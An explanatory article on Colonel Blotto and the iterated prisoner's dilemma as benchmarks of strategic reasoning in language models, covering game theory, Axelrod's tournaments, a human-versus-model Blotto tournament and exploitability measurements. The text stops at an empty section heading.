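# Colonel Blotto and the iterated prisoner's dilemma as tests of strategic reasoning in language-model agents

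## The two games and why they are given to language models

Colonel Blotto and the iterated prisoner's dilemma come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide a fixed budget among several battlefields without seeing the other's division, and the larger force wins each battlefield. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In the iterated version, the same two players make that choice many times. Social scientists and biologists have long used the games as simplified models of election campaigns, arms races, trade and mutual aid. In the 2020s, researchers began giving them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to learn how a model chooses when the right choice depends on another player.

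### One round of the prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma in early 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the mathematician Albert Tucker later made up the story of the prisoners to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. In the story, two suspects are held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

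Staying silent is the cooperative move and confessing is defection. Most work on the game replaces prison terms with points, and these are the usual values, with the row player's points first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the cooperator gets the sucker's payoff, S = 0. Two cooperators each get the reward, R = 3, and two defectors each get the punishment, P = 1. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma.

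In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, if the other player cooperates, defecting scores 5 points and cooperating scores 3. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Defecting scores more in both cases, so a player doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. Two players who follow this reasoning get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

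A best response is the move or strategy with the highest expected payoff against a given opponent strategy. In the table, defection is the best response to either move. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation gets 0 points instead of 1. If both players cooperate, either one can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium.

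### What repetition changes

When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. A strategy is then a rule that picks a move for every possible history of play. The best-known strategy is Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

The repeated game usually also requires 2R > T + S, so that two players earn more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. With the standard payoffs, each player averages 3 points a round from steady cooperation and 2.5 from taking turns.

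Much depends on whether the players know when the game will end. Suppose both know that round 100 is the last. No round follows it, so they play it as a single game and both defect. Round 99 then can't influence round 100, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. People rarely play that way. Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not defect throughout, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people play long games of known length much as they play games of unknown length, until the last few rounds.

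Backward induction needs a known last round, so researchers often set a termination probability, the chance that the game ends after each round. One minus this is the continuation probability, w. Against an opponent who plays Tit for Tat, a player who always cooperates expects 3/(1 − w) points in total. A player who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w), which is less than steady cooperation earns if w exceeds 1/2. A player could also alternate, defecting for 5 points and then cooperating for 0 so that Tit for Tat cooperates again. This yields 5/(1 − w²), which is less than steady cooperation earns if w exceeds 2/3. No other deviations need checking, because Tit for Tat's choice depends only on the opponent's previous move. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is therefore a best response to Tit for Tat whenever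 the chance of another round is above 2/3, and two Tit for Tat players are in Nash equilibrium.

Two players who defect forever are also in equilibrium. If the game is likely enough to continue, there are equilibria with any share of mutual cooperation from none to all, a result known as the folk theorem. So there is no single correct way to play, and the best strategy depends on the opponent. Permanent defection scores highest against opponents who ignore history, while permanent cooperation scores highest against opponents who cooperate until the first defection and then defect forever.

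### Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied that dependence in an experiment. He invited game theorists to submit computer programs for the iterated game and received fourteen. Each program played every other, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. According to the survey *Evolutionary games on graphs*, each game lasted 200 rounds and Axelrod ran the whole round robin five times. Tit for Tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod called it the simplest of the candidates.

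The second tournament drew 63 strategies from people who knew the results of the first, and Tit for Tat won again. This time the entrants did not know how long a game would last. Axelrod told them that each move had a 0.00346 probability of ending the game, which makes the median length 200 moves, but he actually drew five lengths in advance and used them for every pair. He explained that Tit for Tat won because it is never the first to defect, answers a defection at once, cooperates again as soon as the other player does, and is easy for others to understand. It also never outscores its partner in a game, and Axelrod concluded that it succeeds by eliciting cooperation from others.

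Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original Fortran code of the 63 entries and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's entry is a more elaborate variant of Tit for Tat that checks every 25 moves whether its opponent looks random or hostile. Tit for Tat was therefore the most likely winner of Axelrod's single run, but another entry could well have won with different random numbers.

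The field was also unusually cooperative, with an average cooperation rate of 75%. When Knight and colleagues added 209 strategies from a modern software library, Borufsen's entry ranked highest of the original 63, at 16th of 272. Learning algorithms had tuned seven of the top eight. A little noise also hurts Tit for Tat. If a move is occasionally changed by mistake, two Tit for Tat players fall into long runs of alternating retaliation, and over a long game their average drops towards 2.25 points a round, the same as two players tossing coins. With a 1% error rate in the original field, Borufsen's entry finished tenth, ahead of Tit for Tat.

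A player's opponent pool is the set of strategies it is matched against, and a score in either game means little unless the pool is known. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Tit for Tat deserves its fame as a robust strategy among players who reciprocate, but it is not the best choice against every pool, so a language model that plays something else has not necessarily made a mistake.

### Colonel Blotto

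The French mathematician Émile Borel first described Colonel Blotto in 1921. According to the HET Website's profile *Émile Borel, 1871-1956*, he also formulated the idea of a mixed strategy, which the game needs.

A small version shows why. Each player has 8 units to place on 3 fields, in whole numbers, and must use them all. There are 45 ways to do it. The players reveal their allocations at the same moment, the larger number takes each field, equal numbers split it, and whoever takes more fields wins. (Some versions pay by the number of fields instead. The example below comes out the same either way.) Now compare three allocations:

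| Match | Field 1 | Field 2 | Field 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,3,2) against (6,2,0) | 3 < 6 | 3 > 2 | 2 > 0 | (3,3,2) |
| (6,2,0) against (5,0,3) | 6 > 5 | 2 > 0 | 0 < 3 | (6,2,0) |
| (5,0,3) against (3,3,2) | 5 > 3 | 0 < 3 | 3 > 2 | (5,0,3) |

The even spread beats the heavy concentration, which beats the two-field plan, which beats the even spread. As in rock, paper, scissors, none of the three is best overall.

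None of the remaining 42 allocations is safe either. Every plan puts at least 3 units on one field, which leaves a total of at most 5 for the other two. An opponent who knows the plan can concede the field with the largest pile and put one more unit than the plan does on each of the others. This takes at most 7 of the opponent's 8 units and wins two fields to one. Every fixed plan therefore loses to some other plan, so no pair of fixed plans can be a Nash equilibrium, because at least one player must lose or tie and could have won by switching plans.

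The remedy is a mixed strategy, which makes a player unpredictable by drawing each move at random from a probability distribution. If the three allocations in the table were the only ones allowed, playing each with probability one third would be an equilibrium strategy. It would win, tie and lose equally often against each of the three, so an opponent could not gain by switching from one allocation to another.

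When all 45 allocations are allowed, the same mixture loses every time to (0,4,4), which gives up the first field and wins the other two against each of (3,3,2), (6,2,0) and (5,0,3). This makes (0,4,4) a best response to the mixture. A strategy's exploitability is how much an opponent who knows it could gain by playing a best response, and this mixture's exploitability is as high as possible. Drawing at random doesn't protect a player if the allocations in the draw share a weakness. (0,4,4) can also be beaten, since it loses to (1,5,2).

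An equilibrium mixture must leave no such opening, and finding one is so hard that the theory took most of a century to develop. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) trace the steps in *Not Yet*. Borel and Jean Ville solved the game for equal budgets on three fields in 1938, Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner extended this to any number of fields in 1950, and Brian Roberson completed the case of unequal budgets in 2006. For games played in whole units, like the example above, Hart (2008) found optimal strategies for all symmetric cases in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*.

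An equilibrium strategy guards against the worst opponent, but it is usually not the way to win a tournament, where the prize goes to whoever best guesses what the other entrants will submit. For example, (5,0,3) is an excellent choice if most of them favour an even spread, but a poor one if they have all thought of that.

### Three kinds of player

A language model can enter these games in different ways, and papers often use the word "strategy" for all of them.

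A prompted model reads the rules and any history so far as text, then answers with its next move or allocation. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-2-70B this way for both games, describing the rules and giving a few worked examples before asking it to choose. Because the same prompt can produce different answers, they asked many times and treated the frequencies of the answers as a mixed strategy.

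A scripted baseline is a fixed, human-written program, such as Tit for Tat or a random allocator, used as an opponent or a standard for comparison.

A model-written program is a complete strategy that a language model writes before play and that runs without the model. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked two models for strategies in plain language, had one of them turn the descriptions into Python code, and ran the code in games of 1,000 rounds. They used programs partly because earlier work had found prompted models poor at noticing simple patterns, such as an opponent who copies their moves. A program can detect such patterns by rule, and people can read and test it before relying on it.

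Prompting a model for each move tests different abilities from asking it to write a program that plays the game. In round 40 of a prisoner's dilemma, a prompted model has to read 39 rounds of history correctly and decide what they imply. A model that writes a program has to anticipate what might happen and specify a response, after which the code tracks the history without error. A model could well be good at one task and bad at the other, so a result for model-written programs is weak evidence about prompted models, and vice versa. The two tasks differ less in a single round of Colonel Blotto, because there is no history to read and a prompted model's list of numbers is already its entire plan.

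### Why researchers use the pair

Colonel Blotto is a game of pure conflict, where one side's win is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described the iterated prisoner's dilemma as "partially competitive and partially cooperative". Each player would like to exploit the other, but both prefer lasting cooperation to lasting mutual defection.

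A good score in the iterated prisoner's dilemma does not necessarily show strategic reasoning. Against Tit for Tat, a model that cooperates in every round out of agreeableness earns 3 points a round, the same as a model that has worked out that its opponent reciprocates. Distinguishing them requires other opponents, such as one that always defects, against which the agreeable model earns nothing. Colonel Blotto has no such agreeable default. Dagaev and colleagues argue that the game has many "reasonable-sounding" rules of thumb whose success depends on what others do, and that a player has to anticipate a distribution of opposing allocations instead of one predictable plan. The number of options adds to the difficulty. In their version, all 100 units can be divided among nine fields in about 352 billion ways.

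The iterated prisoner's dilemma gives a player evidence about its opponent. After ten rounds against Tit for Tat, a player has seen enough to form a view of how its opponent decides, and the player's next moves may show whether it has formed one. In a single round of Blotto, the player must guess what an unknown opponent will do from the rules alone.

Both games are also convenient for experimenters. Scores are exact, so nobody has to judge whether an answer was good. Theory supplies best responses and equilibria for comparison. People have played both games: two colleagues of Flood and Dresher played the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and more than 200 volunteers sent Blotto allocations to Dagaev and colleagues. Scripted opponents need so little compute that Axelrod's tournament has been repeated 25,000 times.

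The games' long history is also a drawback, because the text that language models learn from discusses both games heavily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" in 2025 returned 62,000 results. Tit for Tat is the most famous strategy in that literature, so a model that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move may be repeating what it has read rather than reasoning about the game.

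## Language models against people in a Colonel Blotto tournament

In autumn 2025, Dagaev and colleagues ran three Colonel Blotto tournaments, one among people only and two that also included language models. People took the top ten places in both mixed tournaments, which explains the paper's title, *Not Yet*. As a group, the models did worse than people, but the strongest models scored above the average person. Few studies have made such direct comparisons. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) counts fifteen since 2022 that compare language models with human subjects in strategic games, including bargaining games, public goods games and the prisoner's dilemma.

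### How the tournaments worked

The researchers presented Blotto as an election in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who wins more states gets 1 point, and each gets half a point if they tie. Each entry is a single allocation that faces every other entry once.

The three tournaments differed only in their pool of opponents. Tournament 1 had 205 valid human entries and no models. Tournament 2 had 207 human entries and one from each of several models (23 in all, judging by the published percentages). Tournament 3 had 207 human entries and 207 model entries. People entered through an online form that described all three pools. They could submit a different allocation to each, but most changed their allocations little.

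The human players were volunteers who heard about the contest through YouTube and the researchers' social networks. Their median age was 23, four in five were men, and just over half had a background in mathematics, computing or natural science. The prizes were popular science books and, for the overall winner, lunch with one of the researchers. People who enter such a contest for a book probably like puzzles more than most people do, and so are probably not representative of adults in general.

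Each model was prompted in Russian with the rules, a description of the pool and the goal of scoring as many points as possible. It had to answer in JSON, a machine-readable format, with nine numbers, their total and an explanation. Dagaev and colleagues aimed for about eight entries from each of 26 models in Tournament 3. The models ranged from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to Llama 3.2 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone. If an answer broke the rules, for instance by assigning more than 100 trips, the researchers discarded it and took a replacement from a randomly chosen model. The number of entries per model therefore varied from one for Llama 3.2 3B to twelve for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

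### What people and models submitted

In Tournament 3, people won an average of 4.63 states per duel and models won 4.37. The gap was smaller in Tournament 2, where people won 4.52 and models won 4.36. The best entry in Tournament 3 was human and scored 357 points from 413 matches. Another human entry, (4,13,3,17,21,3,21,5,13), won both earlier tournaments and finished fourth in Tournament 3.

Dagaev and colleagues sorted the entries by how many states received more than 11 trips. This report calls those strong states. They chose 11 because the most even split of 100 trips over nine states gives eight states 11 trips and one state 12. The table shows their results for Tournament 3. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

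| Strong states | Share of human entries | Share of model entries | States won per duel, people | States won per duel, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4% | 5.8% | 5.62 | 5.53 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 3.9% | 5.58 | 5.30 |
| 6 | 9.2% | 3.9% | 5.20 | 5.21 |
| 5 | 48.3% | 18.8% | 4.86 | 4.74 |
| 4 | 16.4% | 4.8% | 4.54 | 4.60 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 2.9% | 3.98 | 4.40 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 5.3% | 2.82 | 4.13 |
| 1 | 6.8% | 27.1% | 3.29 | 4.14 |
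| None | about 2% | about 27.5% | – | about 3.9 |

Almost half of the people chose five strong states, compared with fewer than a fifth of the model entries. Model entries were about four times as likely to have exactly one strong state (27.1% against 6.8%), which is what a near-equal split produces.

The paper has no row for entries without a strong state, but its shares for models add up to only 72.5%. The other 57 model entries must have had no strong states, because the only other possibility, nine, would take at least 108 trips. An entry with no strong states uses at most 99 trips, which leaves at least one unspent. A player who puts 11 trips in every state loses 5–4 to an opponent who does the same but adds the last trip to one state. Of the 207 model entries, 113 had one strong state or none.

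Not all of these were near-equal splits. A player has exactly one strong state whether they put all 100 trips in one state or put 20 in one and 10 in each of the others. People with one strong state won 3.29 states per duel, compared with 4.14 for models, which suggests that some of those people had put nearly all their trips in one state.

The two groups did about equally well when they chose the same kind of plan. With five strong states, for example, people won 4.86 states per duel and models won 4.74. Reweighting the models' average for each kind of plan by how often people used it gives about 4.71 states per duel, slightly more than people won. So the gap in states won comes from how often the models spread their trips almost evenly.

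The models' numbers were also more predictable. In Tournament 3, 84.8% of the amounts in model entries ended in 0, 1 or 2, compared with 61.4% in human entries, according to the full digit table of Dagaev and colleagues. Amounts ending in 1 made up 42.9% of the models' amounts and 18.5% of the humans'. Predictable numbers are a weakness in Blotto because an opponent who expects 11 can take the state with 12. The researchers conclude that the models used stock templates that "sound" reasonable without adapting them to the likely opponents. However, the high share of amounts ending in 1 is not separate evidence for this, since anyone who divides 100 by nine will write many 11s.

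### Reasoning in steps

The classification by strong states comes from *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012), which adapts level-k reasoning to Blotto. In the standard level-k model, a level-0 player makes the obvious move, a level-1 player plays the best response to that move, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on.

Arad and Rubinstein ran an online Blotto tournament with 4,605 students in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of the Israeli business newspaper *Calcalist*. Each player divided 120 troops among six fields. The obvious move is to put 20 on each field, and about 11% of each group did so. The standard model is hard to apply at the next step because a great many allocations beat the even split on five of the six fields. There is therefore no single level-1 move, and a level-2 player would have to work out a best response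 to all of them at once.

Arad and Rubinstein proposed that people think about features of an allocation, such as how many fields to strengthen. A player who expects an even split gives up one field and puts 24 troops on each of the others. A player who expects this response gives up two fields and puts 30 troops on each of the remaining four. Arad and Rubinstein doubted that giving up a third field was an improvement, and ended the sequence at two.

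People can reason in similar steps about the last digit of an allocation. Most amounts in the experiment were multiples of ten. A player who expects many 30s can win those fields with 31, and a player who expects 31 can beat that with 32.

The same allocation, (2,31,31,31,23,2), won among both the students and the newspaper readers. The winning reader explained that other people would abandon some fields or leave a single soldier there, so two soldiers would be enough to beat them. The 31s were meant to beat players who put 30 on each of four fields.

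### Why the winning entry worked

The same sequence of levels applies with nine states and 100 trips. A player who expects the near-equal split (12,11,11,11,11,11,11,11,11) can give up the first state and submit (0,13,13,13,13,12,12,12,12), which wins 8–1. Dagaev and colleagues call this strategy Level 1. Each further level gives up one more state, so Level 4 has five strong states.

The plans in this table illustrate each step, with results worked out by hand. The last column shows how the allocation that won Tournaments 1 and 2, (4,13,3,17,21,3,21,5,13), does against each plan.

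| Plan | Strong states | Result against the plan above | Result of the winning entry against this plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12,11,11,11,11,11,11,11,11) | 1 | – | wins 5–4 |
| (0,13,13,13,13,12,12,12,12) | 8 | wins 8–1 | wins 5.5–3.5 |
| (0,0,15,15,14,14,14,14,14) | 7 | wins 7.5–1.5 | wins 5–4 |
| (0,0,0,17,17,17,17,16,16) | 6 | wins 7–2 | wins 5.5–3.5 |
| (20,20,20,20,20,0,0,0,0) | 5 | wins 5–4 | wins 5–4 |

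The winning entry beats every plan in the table by a small margin. Against (20,20,20,20,20,0,0,0,0), it loses the first four states, wins the fifth with 21 trips to 20, and wins all four states that the opponent left empty. It sent only 3 and 5 trips to two of those four.

Small amounts in weak states matter because an opponent who puts everything into five states has nothing in the other four, and one trip to each is enough to win them. The player then needs only one of the five states that the opponent has defended. The winning entry puts only 15 trips into its four weakest states, which leaves 85 for the other five. Arad and Rubinstein saw the same habit in their two tournaments, where all 30 of the leading allocations put one, two or three troops on exactly two of the six fields.

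Concentrating on five states makes sense because five out of nine is a majority. A player who puts 25 trips in each of four states will usually win those four but lose the match unless they also win a fifth. In Tournament 1, people with four strong states still did well, winning 4.76 states per duel, but those with two or three did much worse.

Like every fixed plan, the winning entry can be beaten. Against a plan that puts 20 trips in each of five states and none in the other four, it wins only if the opponent has put 20 trips in at least one of the two states where it has 21. It therefore beats 105 of the 126 possible plans of this kind and loses to the other 21. It did well because few opponents happened to submit a plan that beat it.

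How well a plan did depended on the other entries in the pool. People with eight strong states won 4.36 states per duel in Tournament 1 and 5.62 in Tournament 3, after more than a hundred model entries with one strong state or none had joined. People with four strong states fell from 4.76 to 4.54. A player with eight strong states beats a near-equal split almost everywhere, while a player with four loses most of the other five states to an opponent who has 11 trips in each.

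### Whether the strongest models lost to people

Averages over all 207 model entries combine very different systems. Dagaev and colleagues publish each model's average points in Tournament 3 but not the average for people, which can be worked out from the rules.

Each of the 414 entries played every other entry once, for a total of 414 × 413 / 2 = 85,491 matches, and each match distributed 1 point between the two entries. The models earned 36,316.5 points, or about 175 per entry, calculated by multiplying each model's average by its number of entries and summing the results. The 207 human entries earned the remaining 49,174.5 points, or about 238 each. These averages can be compared directly because all entries faced nearly the same opponents.

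| Player | Average points in Tournament 3 | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 294 | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 291 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 277 | 10 |
| o3 | 268 | 8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 238 | 8 |
| **Average human entry (arithmetic)** | **238** | **207** |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 210 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 178 | 12 |
| **Average model entry (arithmetic)** | **175** | **207** |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 156 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 92 | 9 |
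| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 scored 30 to 56 points higher than the average person, and a fifth model scored about the same. The paper's claim that humans outperform language models is therefore true of the two groups overall, but not of these four models compared with the average human entrant.

Small models do not account for the low model average. Without the 30 entries from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), the average rises only from 175 to 186. Large models such as Llama 3.1 405B and capable commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored well below the human average. In general, size was a poor guide to performance. For example, Qwen3 8B averaged 169 points, while the larger Qwen3 32B averaged 79.

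Half of the pool consisted of model entries, so a strong model could have collected most of its points from weak models and done badly against people. The published tables do not separate points won against people from points won against models, but they do limit what the split could have been. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had won only half of the available points against people, as the average person did, it would have needed about 92% of the available points against other models to reach 294. The tournament winner managed 86% against the whole pool, so Gemini very probably did better than the average person against human opponents as well. The same calculation gives 91% for Grok 4 and about 80% for o3. The figure for o3 is high but possible, so o3's advantage over people could come from beating other models.

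No model entry scored more than 340 points, the score of the tenth-placed human. If the 207 model entries had been as good and as varied as the human ones, the chance of a top ten without any models would have been roughly one in a thousand. The result is therefore meaningful evidence about the models as a group, but much weaker evidence about the four best models, which had only 36 entries between them. Thirty-six entries from the same population as the human ones would miss the top ten about one time in five (own calculation). Repeated answers from the same model also tend to be similar, which hurts their chances of a top place because a varied group is more likely to include a few lucky outliers.

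Each model had eight to ten entries, so the order among the top four is uncertain. Their advantage over the average person is also a modest finding, but it runs counter to the paper's title.

### States won and matches won

People's lead over the models was larger in match points than in states. People averaged 4.63 states to the models' 4.37, but they won about 65% of the points in matches between a person and a model, a share calculated by excluding the 21,321 points that people won from each other. In those same matches, people won only about 4.76 of the nine states on average. A small average lead in states is enough to win most matches if many of the wins are 5–4.

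Average states won and matches won can rank plans in opposite orders. This happens among three entries from the worked example: the near-equal split, the plan with eight strong states, and the winning entry. The plan with eight strong states beats the near-equal split 8–1 and loses to the winning entry 3.5–5.5, so it averages 5.75 states and wins one of its two matches. The winning entry averages 5.25 states but wins both of its matches.

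In Tournament 3, the players with seven or eight strong states won the most states per duel, but Dagaev and colleagues conclude that five strong states were the key to success and that lower levels offered no clear advantage. They base this on a regression, which estimates how many points are associated with each kind of plan after adjusting for age, sex, education and similar factors. Human entries with five strong states earned 34, 41 and 44 more points in the three tournaments than entries with one. Plans with six, seven or eight strong states had no significant advantage.

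The paper does not specify whether these are match points or prize points, and it uses "points" for both. Prize points went only to the top 100 places in each tournament, from 200 for first place down to 1 for the hundredth. The numbers are about the right size for prize points. For a typical participant with one strong state in Tournament 3, the regression predicts only a handful of points, whereas the average person earned about 238 from matches. There were 5,481 prize points in all, or about 26 per person if people had won them all.

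If this reading is right, the regression shows what helped people reach the top of the table, with 101st place counted the same as last place. It does not show that seven or eight strong states were poor choices on average. The evidence on those choices is also thin, because only 15 people in Tournament 3 made them.

### What an allocation reveals about reasoning

Dagaev and colleagues call their categories levels of reasoning, but they observed only the nine numbers in each allocation. They acknowledge that players can reach the same allocation in different ways. A person with five strong states may have reasoned through every level, or may just have noticed that five is a majority of nine.

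There is some independent evidence that people do reason in these steps. Arad and Rubinstein found that students who chose the even split took a median of 113 seconds, while those who strengthened four or five fields took more than 180. The newspaper readers had also played a simpler game in which each player requests between 91 and 100 shekels and earns a bonus of 100 for asking for exactly one shekel less than the other. In that game, requests of 97, 98 and 99 are signs of one to three steps of thinking. About 55% of the readers who strengthened four or five fields in Blotto had made one of those requests, compared with 35% of those who chose the even split. The connection is real but loose, since many people reasoned in steps in only one of the games.

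Arad and Penczynski (2024), in *Multi-dimensional reasoning in competitive resource allocation games*, found more direct evidence by having players form teams of two and discuss their choice in writing before making it. In these messages, the vast majority of players talked about features of a strategy rather than particular allocations.

Nobody has validated the categories in this way for language models. A model's answer with five strong states could come from thinking about opponents or from a remembered discussion of Blotto tournaments, in which such plans often win. A near-equal split is the obvious level-0 move, but it could also come from a model that reasoned at length about its opponents and found no way to predict them. The level labels are best taken as descriptions of allocations. They show that models chose different plans from people, but not how either group chose them.

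The last digit of an amount cannot by itself distinguish strategic from stereotyped play. Arad and Rubinstein treated amounts ending in 1 or 2 as a sign of strategic thought, and players who used them did score better. Dagaev and colleagues treat the abundance of the same digits in model entries as a sign of stereotyped play. Both can be right, because 21 is one more than a popular round number, while 11 is only about a ninth of 100.

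### One prompt and the models of 2025

The title's "not yet" refers to the models of autumn 2025, which are no longer the strongest. The research organisation Epoch AI compiles a capability index from many benchmarks, on which the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 146 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scores 155. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of the tournament with later models. A higher score on general benchmarks does not guarantee better play in Blotto. The best models of 2025 were already above the human average, so there is little reason to expect their successors to fall below it, but it is harder to guess whether they would reach the top ten.

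*MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a large competition held in 2025 that included 9,319 games of Colonel Blotto. The agents played each other over repeated rounds and no people took part, so the results rank the agents against one another but do not show how they compare with people.

The other main limit is that every model entry in Tournament 3 came from the same Russian prompt, so the study cannot separate a model's ability at Blotto from its response to that wording. The prompt also required the nine numbers before the explanation, so a model that does not reason before answering had to choose an allocation before writing anything about its opponents. This could matter a good deal, since Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons first, averaged 210 points, while an ordinary version of Kimi K2 averaged 129. But reasoning first did not always help, as Qwen3 Next Thinking averaged only 111.

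Neither people nor models received feedback, but people had until the deadline to think about their entries and could try allocations against each other on paper. The prompt did not ask any model to list likely opponents and test a few allocations against them before choosing. Dagaev and colleagues note that other prompts, repeated sampling or feedback might change how the models play.

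## Prompting alone against prompting with simulated play in Colonel Blotto

Everyone in the human tournament submitted a single allocation, so players had to guess what others would do but did not need to hide their own habits. A player facing an opponent who has studied those habits needs a mixed strategy, because every fixed allocation loses to some other one. Kempinski and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-70B could produce a good mixture, first by prompting alone and then with a program that simulated matches between the model's suggestions. Simulation helped, but even the best mixture was only somewhat harder to exploit than picking an allocation at random, which takes no reasoning.

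### The equilibrium mixture

The classical theory covers players who have equal budgets, can divide them as finely as they like, and want to win as many fields as possible. Gross and Wagner (1950), in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, solved this game for any number of fields, and Roberson, in *The Colonel Blotto game*, worked out how the amount on each field must vary in equilibrium. With a budget of B and n fields, every amount between 0 and 2B/n is equally likely on each field. With 100 units and ten fields, each field gets between 0 and 20.

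Against such an opponent, a player who sends 5 units to a field wins it a quarter of the time, and one who sends 10 wins it half the time. Each unit, up to 20 per field, adds one twentieth to the chance of winning that field. A player with 100 units therefore wins five fields on average, however the units are divided, as long as no field gets more than 20. Any units beyond 20 on a field are wasted, so no allocation wins more than half of the fields on average.

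The amounts must also add up to exactly 100 in every draw, so a player cannot draw them independently. If the number of fields is even, the player can pair them up, draw a number x between 0 and 20 for each pair, and put x units on one field and 20 − x on the other. An odd number of fields needs a more complicated method.

This strategy is not always safe when the prize goes to whoever wins more fields. Suppose each player has 12 units to place on six fields, and one player splits 4 units at random within each of three fixed pairs of fields. An opponent who submits (3, 3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), with the first two fields forming a pair, wins three fields on average, as the theory predicts. But this opponent wins the match 28% of the time, loses it 25% of the time, and ties the rest. When the goal is a majority, a player also has to consider how the amounts on different fields vary together.

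The two goals coincide in the game from the first section, where each player divides 8 units among three fields. Winning all three fields, or winning two and tying the third, would take more units than the opponent has, so the winner always leads by exactly one field. In one equilibrium, each player picks (5,3,0), (5,2,1) or (4,3,1) with equal probability, then assigns the three numbers to the fields in random order.

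Each field then gets 1, 3 or 5 units with probability 2/9 each, and 0, 2 or 4 units with probability 1/9 each. An opponent's chance of winning a field minus their chance of losing it is −8/9 with no units there, and rises by 1/3 with each unit up to the fifth. Over three fields and 8 units, this adds up to −24/9 + 8/3 = 0. On average, every allocation with at most 5 units on any field therefore breaks even, and all others lose.

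### Measuring exploitability

Let u(s, σ) be the average payoff of strategy s against strategy σ, where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1. The exploitability of σ is

e(σ) = max over s of u(s, σ) − u(σ, σ).

The last term is zero in Blotto with equal budgets, because a strategy breaks even against itself. Exploitability is then the average payoff of the best response, which lies between 0 and 1.

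One best response to a player who always submits (3,3,2) is (4,4,0), which wins the first two fields every time. Its payoff is 1, so the exploitability of (3,3,2) is 1 − 0 = 1. Every other fixed allocation also has an exploitability of 1.

Now suppose a program picks each of the 45 allocations with equal probability. A hand count of all the match-ups shows that the best response is the even split, (3,3,2), which beats 21 allocations, ties with 17 and loses to 7. Its average payoff is (21 − 7)/45, or about 0.31. These figures give three scripted baselines for judging a language model:

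| Scripted baseline | What it submits | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | (3,3,2) every time | 1 |
| Uniform random | Any of the 45 allocations, with equal probability | 0.31 |
| Equilibrium sampling | (5,3,0), (5,2,1) or (4,3,1), in random order | 0 |

A player can be highly exploitable even if its results against one opponent don't show it. For example, the equal split breaks even against equilibrium sampling, but an opponent who expects it can beat it every time.

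### Prompting alone

Kempinski and colleagues used a Blotto game with 45 allocations, which matches the one above. With direct prompting, their simplest method, Llama-2-70B chose all 45 allocations almost equally often.

The researchers judged 12 of the model's 13 favoured allocations easy to defeat. The two most common left two fields empty, so they could tie but never win. Most of the others left one field empty, which the researchers describe as a clear disadvantage. That description seems too harsh, since (5,3,0) is part of the equilibrium mixture above. However, (5,3,0) does poorly against uniform random play, averaging a payoff of 2/45, compared with 14/45 for the even split.

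The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They asked Llama-2-70B to explain what it expected the opponent to play and then choose a response. In a further step, they had the model respond to its own first suggestion. Chain-of-thought prompting produced more allocations that beat a random choice, but not consistently strong ones, and the further step brought no significant improvement. Comparing the model's last choice with the one before it showed a success rate of only 2%.

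Both kinds of prompting still had low exploitability, which Kempinski and colleagues attribute to "redundancy rather than optimisation". A player who submits every allocation about equally often is hard for an opponent to anticipate. Uniform random play has an exploitability score of 0.31, even though it uses no information about how to win a field. But it loses an average of 0.13 points per match against equilibrium sampling, because it sometimes puts 6 or more units on one field. So a low exploitability score is evidence of understanding only if it is well below the score for random play, or if the player also earns good payoffs.

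### Three loops around the model

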